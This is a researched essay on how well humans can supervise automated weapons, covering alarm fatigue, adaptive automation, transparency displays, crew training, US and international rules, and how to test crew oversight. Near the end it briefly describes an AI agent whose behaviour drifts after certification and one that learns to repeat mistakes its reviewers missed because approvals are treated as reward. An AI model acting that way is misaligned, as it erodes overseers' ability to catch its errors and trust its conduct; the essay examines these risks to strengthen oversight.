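An alarm can direct an overloaded operator to the one track that matters, but people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey by Vectra AI, a security software company, in which teams defending computer networks received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. They said 83% were false and that they couldn't deal with 67%. The paper also reports that between 85% and 99.4% of hospital alarms are invalid. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues reported in 2015 that nurses at a children's hospital responded more slowly the more needless alarms they had heard in the previous two hours.

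False alarms can do more harm than missed events. In a 2007 experiment by Stephen Dixon and colleagues, a system that often missed faults made people rely on it less when no alarm sounded. A system that gave many false alarms had the same effect and also made people respond less well when an alarm did sound.

False alerts do not always make operators respond more slowly or ignore real alerts. In 2009 Wickens and colleagues published an analysis of almost 500 collision alerts at five American air traffic control centres, about 45% of which were false. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond, and there was no evidence that they ignored more of the real ones. They had often begun to separate the aircraft before the alert came. Controllers can see that two aircraft are converging, so a false alert may still make sense to them. A weapons operator would probably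 find an alert easier to trust if it showed the evidence behind it.

Designers can also cut false alarms by raising the threshold for an alert, but the system will then miss more real threats. They can avoid these additional misses by instead grouping related alerts and leaving out those the operator can't act on.

### Help that arrives when workload rises

Adaptive automation takes over some of the work when an operator seems overloaded and gives it back later. In a 2009 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people supervised simulated drones and ground robots while watching a map for changes. Some always had software that recognised targets for them, some never had it, and some got it only if they had been missing changes on the map. Both constant and adaptive help improved change detection and situation awareness, but adaptive help improved detection more and reduced workload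 more.

In that experiment, the operator's performance triggered the help. Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell used signals from the body instead in a 2007 drone simulation with ten people. Help improved performance more when the computer used a threshold set for each person than when it used the group's average. This fits the earlier evidence that no single workload score marks overload for everyone, and it means a new operator would need a calibration session.

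Software can also take over or return a task at a bad moment. Suppose it takes over aircraft identification when an operator's estimated workload rises above 80 and returns it when the estimate falls below 80. Taking the task away lowers the workload, so the software soon hands the task back, which raises the workload again. A lower threshold for returning the task, such as 60, would stop this switching. But the operator might then get the task back in a lull just before the next wave of missiles, without knowing which aircraft had answered radio calls.

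Kohn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *An Approach and Three-Dimension Taxonomy for Adaptive User Interfaces*, try to limit how much changes to an interface disrupt the operator's work. They rate each change by how disruptive it is and how strongly it affects the operator. Their system uses stronger measures, such as delaying tasks or having the software choose a single recommended action, only when workload becomes very high. It also reduces workload before it tries to improve situation awareness, because an overloaded operator can't absorb more information.

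Conklin and colleagues propose estimating workload from the tactical situation instead of measuring the operator. Their example is a submariner who tracks nearby vessels and also reviews an AI system's warnings about computer intrusions. The software would rate the crew's workload as high if, for example, there was a torpedo in the water, the submarine was tracking more than 15 vessels, or it had manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. The software would then handle more of the minor warnings itself. If the submarine could communicate, the software could send doubtful cases to specialists ashore.

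This proposal is untested. Conklin and colleagues describe the link between these conditions and poorer reviewing as a hypothesis, and warn that operators might start approving whatever still reaches them. They would therefore record every warning the software handled and have operators review a sample. The system also treats the number of alerts as a sign of load, so an intruder could flood the display to make it hide the less obvious traces of an attack.

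### Showing what the software is doing

Jessie Chen, a US Army researcher, and her colleagues developed a widely used model of transparency. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes its three levels. At the first level, the display shows the system's goals and proposed action. The second adds the system's reasoning, and the third adds a prediction of what will happen next, with its uncertainty.

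Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested this on 131 students, who chose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. Software recommended one, and its advice was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display showed little beyond how much weight the software gave to speed, fuel and concealment. For the other half, it also showed the calculations and projected results. These are the results for the 64 students who received no information about the software's confidence:

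| | Basic display | Display with reasoning and projections |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 2.6 |

At these rates, a student would make about 82 correct decisions in 100 missions with the basic display and 86 or 87 with the fuller one. Almost all of the gain came from students accepting correct recommendations more often. Of the 25 wrong recommendations in every 100, they accepted about 7 with either display. Working alone in practice sessions, the students had been right 84% of the time, so the software with the basic display may not have helped them.

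The other 67 students could also see whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They rejected 74% of the wrong advice when the software was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident. They also rejected more good advice when confidence was lower, so the information brought no overall benefit. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier study of aircraft icing in which confidence information reduced automation bias, but many pilots rejected all low-confidence advice.

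Other experiments conflict on whether transparency helps people tell good advice from bad. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* includes studies in which transparency helped people both accept good advice and reject bad advice. In at least one other experiment, it made people worse at distinguishing them. Puscas also warns that explanations can weaken human control by making an interface more complex.

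Differences in what displays show may explain some of this disagreement. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) describes experiments with 48 people who had worked in air traffic control. They used software that recommended how to keep aircraft apart and was always right until it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring an aircraft too close to a third one. People who had a side view of the aircraft's altitudes handled this first failure much better and scored higher on situation awareness.

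The side view let the controllers check the advice against the positions of the aircraft. An explanation mainly shows how the software reached its answer, so Tatasciore's students had to compare it with the map to spot a mistake. For a weapons crew, a plot of an aircraft's altitude or a warning that the IFF equipment is faulty may therefore be more useful than an explanation of why the software labelled the aircraft "hostile".

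### Tracking the operator's eyes

Software can also check whether an operator has looked at something important. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) had 25 military students protect a simulated convoy using three drones. If a student missed a critical change for three seconds, such as the loss of a drone, the display added a message or a blinking box. Each student was meant to do one session with these cues and one without.

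Scores were higher with the cues overall, but the improvement was significant only for people who did the session without cues first. Those who started with the cues scored about the same both times. We would expect this pattern if the cues and practice helped about equally, because the two effects would add up in the first group and cancel out in the second. Jei and colleagues recommend a new trial with separate groups to rule out the effect of practice. The cues did not significantly speed up people's first decision after an interruption.

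The sessions without cues used no other alert in their place, so the trial cannot show whether the eye tracker is better than an ordinary alarm. An alarm would avoid the three-second wait. However, 88% of participants said they had not noticed the cues, which suggests that cues can avoid annoying people if they appear only when needed.

Eye tracking has helped much less when the computer has no data on what the person is looking for. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reports six experiments that found essentially no benefit from showing people where they had looked, and *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports a similar result. An eye tracker may therefore help operators notice that a known track has changed course, but it probably won't help them find a hidden vehicle in drone video.

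### What the Navy learned after the Vincennes

Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), the Navy's research programme after the Vincennes shootdown, developed an experimental display that plotted each track's altitude and movement over time, so an officer could see at a glance whether an aircraft was climbing. Another panel listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what the aircraft was doing. In a small simulator trial, experienced officers using the display were aware of more of the critical tracks, took more defensive action against imminent threats, and spent less time asking one another for basic facts.

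TADMUS researchers also trained crews to communicate better under stress. In a study published in 1999, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught teams of naval officers to recognise when colleagues were overloaded and to pass on information before being asked. Some team leaders also learned to give short, regular summaries of the situation. The trained teams performed better in simulated air defence than teams without this training.

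Marvin Cohen and colleagues taught officers to treat their view of a track as a story and look for evidence that didn't fit. The officers also learned to ask first whether they had time for this, and to act at once if they didn't. Trained officers considered more of the conflicting evidence.

The programme also taught instructors to lead debriefs in which crews examined their own teamwork. Debriefs have unusually good support from other research. In 2013 Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Debriefs take no time during an engagement, but a crew has to train together to benefit fully, and the Gettysburg had spent little time with its strike group.

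### Practising failures and challenges

Operators can practise with software that makes mistakes. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, 24 people used a diagnostic aid for a simulated life-support system. Those who had seen it fail in training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but sometimes still checked too little and followed wrong advice.

Drills work less well if people know what is coming. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies such as a stall. The pilots responded well when an emergency came in the form they knew from training, but their responses to unexpected versions varied much more and were often slower. In a 2018 experiment by Annemarie Landman and colleagues, 20 pilots practised handling faults in a simulator, and those who trained on varied and unpredictable faults did better in a surprise test. Air-defence crews could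 likewise practise with false missile tracks, faulty IFF equipment and wrong labels, all introduced without warning. The drills could mix these problems with simulated attacks so that crews do not learn to doubt everything.

A crew member who spots a mistake still has to persuade the person in command. Under the "two-challenge rule", someone with a concern raises it, and raises it again if the answer is inadequate. If the second answer is also inadequate, they take over or call in someone else, depending on the organisation. In a 2009 study by May Pian-Smith and colleagues, 40 trainee anaesthetists challenged senior doctors more effectively after practising the rule. A 2008 meta-analysis by Paul O'Connor and colleagues found that teamwork training for crews had large effects on attitudes and behaviour, but found too little evidence to say whether it prevented accidents.

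On the Vincennes, such a rule would have required someone to answer "possible COMAIR" by giving a reason or checking the altitude, rather than just raising a hand. This takes at least several seconds, so the rule suits an unidentified aircraft that is still minutes away. Against a fast missile, a crew could agree beforehand that any challenge stops the launch, but they could then lose the ship because of one mistaken challenge.

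### Sharing the work or automating it within limits

Designers can also keep operators involved by automating only part of a task. Wickens describes an experiment in which people steered a simulated robotic arm unaided, with a line showing the best path, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The autopilot gave the best results while the path was correct. On the seventh trial the line led into a table, and people with the autopilot did worst. The line alone helped less than the autopilot when the path was correct, but did little harm when it was wrong.

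Intermediate automation therefore lowers performance somewhat but improves the response to failures. This is a good tradeoff for an ambiguous aircraft several minutes away, because the operator has time to use their understanding, but a poor one for a missile that leaves only four seconds.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, which is about software security, gives a rule that also makes sense for weapons. If there is less time than a competent reviewer needs, the machine should act without review, within limits that people set beforehand. For weapons, Puscas lists limits on target types and on where the system may operate.

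Suppose a ship's system may fire by itself only at objects flying below 50 metres and faster than 600 metres per second. Airliners and returning fighters would not normally meet both conditions. In the earlier example, the faster missile, at 850 metres per second, would meet them, but the slower one, at 300 metres per second, would not. A friendly jet can also fly at 300 metres per second, and the Gettysburg fired because its crew mistook one for a missile. The slower missile leaves the operator about 47 seconds, so in this example there is time for a person to identify the target that most needs it.

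Limits don't protect against false data. A rule based on speed would have allowed the Patriot launch at a false missile track in 2003. Requiring a second sensor to confirm the object would reduce this risk but may use up time. People also have to set the limits correctly and withdraw permission to fire when conditions change, so they still need training, rest and accurate information before the attack begins.

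### The measures compared

The last column assumes that the operator has about four seconds to decide.

| Measure | Limit it addresses | Strength of evidence | Does it work with seconds left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks and rotation | Falling vigilance | Strong in laboratories, weaker for real crews | Yes, if the rested operator already knows the situation |
| Fixed watch hours | Lost sleep | Moderate | Yes, but only with enough sleep |
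| Planted targets | Missing rare targets | Moderate, for similar targets only | Unknown |
| Fewer false alarms | Overload, ignored warnings | Moderate, with conflicting field results | Yes, if the alarm comes at once |
| Adaptive automation | Overload | Promising, from small simulations | Only if control does not change hands at that moment |
| Routing reviews by load | Overload | None yet; a proposal | Unknown |
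| Showing the software's reasoning | Poor understanding | Good for accepting correct advice, mixed for catching errors | No |
| Showing the software's confidence | Misplaced trust | Mixed | Unlikely |
| Showing the underlying evidence | Poor understanding | Promising, from few trials | Sometimes, if one glance is enough |
| Eye-tracking cues | Missed changes | Weak; one small trial | No, with a three-second delay |
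| Team training and debriefs | Poor communication | Good, mostly from simulations | Yes, because the crew needs to say less |
| Practice with failures | Automation bias | Moderate, from small trials | Partly, for failures the crew can recognise at once |
| Challenge procedures | Unquestioned mistakes | Good for behaviour, little on accidents | Rarely |
| Intermediate automation | Out-of-the-loop problem | Moderate, mostly from students | No |
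| Full automation within narrow limits | Lack of time | Strong case from timing, few public trials | Yes, if the limits and data are right |

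## What the limits mean for rules on human control

Training, rest and better displays make supervision more reliable but don't guarantee that it will work, so governments also have to decide how much human control to require. Many have settled on phrases such as "appropriate human judgment" or "meaningful human control", but none of the main texts sets a minimum time for a decision, a maximum number of systems per person or a share of errors that a supervisor must catch.

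### The US directive

The American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, concerned that a rapid update might shorten testing or leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment.

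Under the 2023 version, designers must allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't explain "appropriate levels", as the Arms Control Association points out. American diplomats wrote in a 2018 paper that no fixed level suits every weapon, and that judgment requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control. A commander who switches on an automatic system in a well-chosen place may therefore comply even if nobody examines the individual targets.

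The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can override, so Patriot in automatic mode qualifies. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The exemptions include supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 version of the rules also exempts supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles, provided they target equipment and not people. Supervisors therefore have the least time with many of the exempt weapons. The exemption is defensible because these weapons have a narrow purpose and armed forces have used some of them for decades, but the presence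 of a supervisor who has four seconds does little to justify it.

CSIS criticizes officials for still applying the definition mainly to drones and munitions, although software increasingly chooses what those weapons attack. It wants the definition to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That wording would still exclude a system in which a person approves each target after 20 seconds.

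### The Red Cross and the Geneva talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has argued since 2021 for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't adequately understand, predict and explain. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons to certain targets, such as objects that are military by nature, and to situations without civilians. It would also limit the duration, area and scale of their use, and require effective human supervision and timely intervention. In its statement *Autonomous weapons* (18 November 2026), the ICRC warned that states must act now to preserve meaningful human control.

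States were then meeting in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. An expert group had spent three years drafting what its mandate calls "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025), a phrase that leaves open whether the instrument would be binding. The chair told a UN meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September.

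The draft discussed in March proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will reports that some participants complained before that session about missing language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The omission matters because an operator can't exercise much judgment over a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict.

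On 20 November the conference extended the drafting to 2028 without opening treaty negotiations. It left the expert group to recommend whether the text should be binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026) in the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporting states halfway through the conference, but the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block a treaty.

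| | Time | Information | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Assumes supervisors can step in before damage becomes unacceptable | Requires a clear interface and feedback on the system's status | Requires training, but sets no limit on workload or watch length |
| ICRC position | Relies on limits on duration and scale to leave time to intervene | Assumes people can foresee what a restricted weapon will do | Requires "effective" supervision, with no measure of it |
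| Geneva draft | Leaves the amount to the context | Assumes users know enough to judge the context | Sets no minimum standard |

Attention is the biggest gap in the rules. An operator supervising twenty drones ten hours into a night shift could satisfy the US directive if the weapon had a readable screen and a working off switch. National lawmakers have not filled this gap either. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a Senate bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in AI-assisted attack planning without defining the phrase.

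### Restricting weapons so that people can control them

The ICRC accepts that people can't examine every engagement as it happens. They can still judge beforehand what a weapon is likely to meet if it operates briefly in a small area. If civilian vehicles enter an area at random, one an hour on average, a weapon active there for six hours will almost certainly meet at least one. For a weapon active for six minutes, the chance is about 10%. A shorter period also gives the commander's information less time to go out of date. A time limit has a large advantage over a veto because it still works if the operator stops paying attention.

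Opponents reply that enemies won't observe the same limits. CSIS argues that Russia is already learning from autonomous drones in Ukraine and that American caution has a downside, though it also says nobody has yet fielded a fully autonomous drone. States may also abandon restrictions when they feel threatened. ThePrint reports that European countries have recently withdrawn from the treaty banning landmines because of Russian threats.

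Limits on a weapon's targets, area and operating time would hamper militaries least where speed matters most, as in defending a ship against missiles. An incoming missile is a military object by nature, and the ship's defences can engage it in a small area within seconds. The limits would be much more restrictive for a drone that has to search a wide area after jamming has cut its radio link. Human cognitive limits make such a drone hard to supervise, but that doesn't settle whether a government should give it up.

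### Relying on machines where people do worse

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, drew a different conclusion from human weakness, arguing from 2009 onwards that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait longer before firing, and it doesn't act out of fear or anger. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians. He also cited "scenario fulfillment", the Navy advisers' explanation for the false reports on the Vincennes. That case supports his argument, because the ship's computer tracked the airliner's altitude correctly throughout.

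Altitude is easy to measure, however. Software has much more trouble telling whether a man with a spade is burying a bomb or a fighter is trying to surrender. Software doesn't panic, but it can still act on false data, as Patriot did when it launched at a missile that didn't exist. One soldier's misjudgment usually affects one engagement, but a software flaw can recur in every copy.

Arkin replies that the software should be compared with real soldiers under stress, not ideal ones. This is reasonable for narrow tasks that engineers can test, but it doesn't follow that the software should be free to start an attack. Armed forces could first let it stop attacks, as Patriot does when a valid Mode 4 reply cancels a shot. On the Vincennes, a similar check could have held the launch when spoken reports that the aircraft was descending contradicted the recorded climb. A mistaken hold could lead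 to the loss of the ship, so the captain would need a quick way to override it.

### Deciding before the mission

The American paper of 2018 suggests another answer, that people exercise judgment mainly when they design and certify a weapon and plan its mission. Two Dutch advisory bodies made a related argument in 2015, placing human control in the wider process of choosing targets and weapons. If an attack leaves an operator four seconds to respond, most of the useful thinking has to happen earlier. Engineers and planners can take weeks, consult specialists and run thousands of simulated engagements, and they don't have to stay alert all night for a rare event.

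But people who decide early can't know everything about the battle. For example, the anti-missile logic behind Patriot's automatic mode was poorly suited to the crowded sky over Iraq.

AI agents make early decisions even harder. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices. Most testing methods depend on the system behaving the same way in testing as it does when troops later use it. An agent that chooses its own sources and remembers earlier work may change from one week to the next, even if nobody updates it. Good test results are then weak evidence of how it will behave later. This is already a practical problem, because in June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents scan intelligence and present options to commanders.

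Richard and colleagues respond by narrowing what testers certify. Testers might approve an agent for one bounded mission, with constraints that the software enforces as it runs and conditions under which the approval expires. These bounds resemble the ICRC's limits on place and duration. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether each military sets the bounds for its own missions or a treaty sets them for everyone.

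The American record is a reason not to leave it entirely to the military. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that officials can waive the directive's senior review in cases of "urgent military need". It also quotes a Pentagon spokesperson saying in 2019, seven years after the first directive, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review.

### Testing whether supervision works

A government that relies on supervisors can measure how well they do the job. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding goals, and each needs its own test.

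| Goal | Test |
|---|---|
| Taking over when the system fails | Stop the automation without warning and time how long the crew needs to resume the task safely |
| Detecting errors | Plant wrong labels or targets and count how many the crew stops in time |
| Doing better together than either would alone | Run the same scenarios with the software alone, the crew alone and both together |

Testers should repeat these runs with light and heavy traffic, and both early and late in a watch. In separate runs, they can freeze the simulation and question the crew, as in SAGAT. They also need to test the abort command over a jammed or delayed link, since spotting an error doesn't help if the order to stop doesn't arrive in time.

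Testers should measure the software's performance before they measure how well a crew supervises it. Richard and colleagues did not assess supervision, partly because that requires experiments on people and partly because nobody can say how far operators should rely on a system until its performance is known. If the software changes, testers have to measure the crew again.

### A worked example

Suppose a ship's air-defence system announces each target and fires 30 seconds later unless the operator stops it. Cancelling a shot takes up to 5 seconds, so a veto counts only if it comes within 25. In each of four conditions, testers run 2,000 simulated engagements and plant 40 faults, each a friendly or civilian aircraft that the software has labelled hostile. All the numbers are invented. To pass, crews must meet four thresholds in every condition:

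- They stop at least 37 of the 40 wrongful shots in time.
- They mistakenly stop no more than 2% of the 1,960 correct shots.
- They answer at least 80% of the awareness questions correctly.
- They prevent more harm than they cause, compared with the software alone, if a wrongful shot is twice as bad as a correct shot stopped.

The navy in this example wants crews to catch more than 80% of faults. If it set the pass mark at 32 out of 40 (80%), crews whose true rate was 80% would pass 59% of the time. With a pass mark of 37, they would pass about 3% of the time. This calculation treats the faults as independent, so testers should use many crews and vary the faults.

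| Condition | Wrongful shots stopped | Correct shots stopped | Awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour, light traffic | 39 of 40 | 10 (0.5%) | 91% | Pass |
| Fourth hour, light traffic | 37 of 40 | 14 (0.7%) | 84% | Pass |
| First hour, heavy traffic | 37 of 40 | 31 (1.6%) | 83% | Pass |
| Fourth hour, heavy traffic | 26 of 40 | 98 (5.0%) | 61% | Fail |

The crews fail even though they stopped 139 of the 160 wrongful shots (87%). An average would have hidden their result in the condition that matters most in a long attack.

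In that condition, the crews did worse than the software alone. They prevented 26 wrongful shots but also stopped 98 correct ones. The agreed scale treats a wrongful shot as twice as bad as stopping a correct one, so the crews' benefit was 52 and their harm was 98. If the navy had treated a wrongful shot as four times as bad, the crews would have done slightly better than the software, by 104 to 98. Because the choice of weights can change which does better, the navy has to set them before anyone sees the results.

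The navy could still approve the system for light traffic, and for heavy traffic if a fresh crew takes over after an hour. If it can't supply a fresh crew, it shouldn't count the tired one as a safeguard, and it has to either restrict the weapon further or justify letting the software act without effective supervision.

Such a test takes a long time. At one engagement a minute, the fourth hour of a watch provides 60 engagements, so 2,000 would take 34 watches. Testers could save time by planting faults more often, but the result would overstate how well crews catch faults, because people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common.

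### Signs that supervision is weakening

A crew that passes a test can get worse later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. An early sign is that reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

The approval rate alone is a poor measure of how well a person reviews a system's recommendations. If 8% of the recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who rejects exactly those approves 92%. A reviewer who approves 92% at random has the same approval rate but stops only 8% of the errors.

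Shorter reviews are also ambiguous, because practice makes people faster. Suppose reviewers took 60 seconds per target in January and 20 seconds in June, and approved 92% in both months. If they caught 18 of 20 planted errors each time, they have probably become more efficient. If they caught only 9 in June, they have stopped checking properly. Commanders can notice the change early by tracking review times, but they need planted errors to tell which has happened.

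Careless approvals can also make the software worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. If developers treat every approval as a sign of good work, an agent can learn to repeat the mistakes its reviewers missed.

A rule could specify in advance what happens when supervision weakens, so that a commander under pressure could not keep the system running just because someone was still pressing "approve". For example, if reviewers caught fewer than 16 of 20 planted errors in a month, the system would lose permission to propose new targets until the reviewers passed a full test again. The threshold is illustrative, and with 20 errors a good team would sometimes fail by chance.
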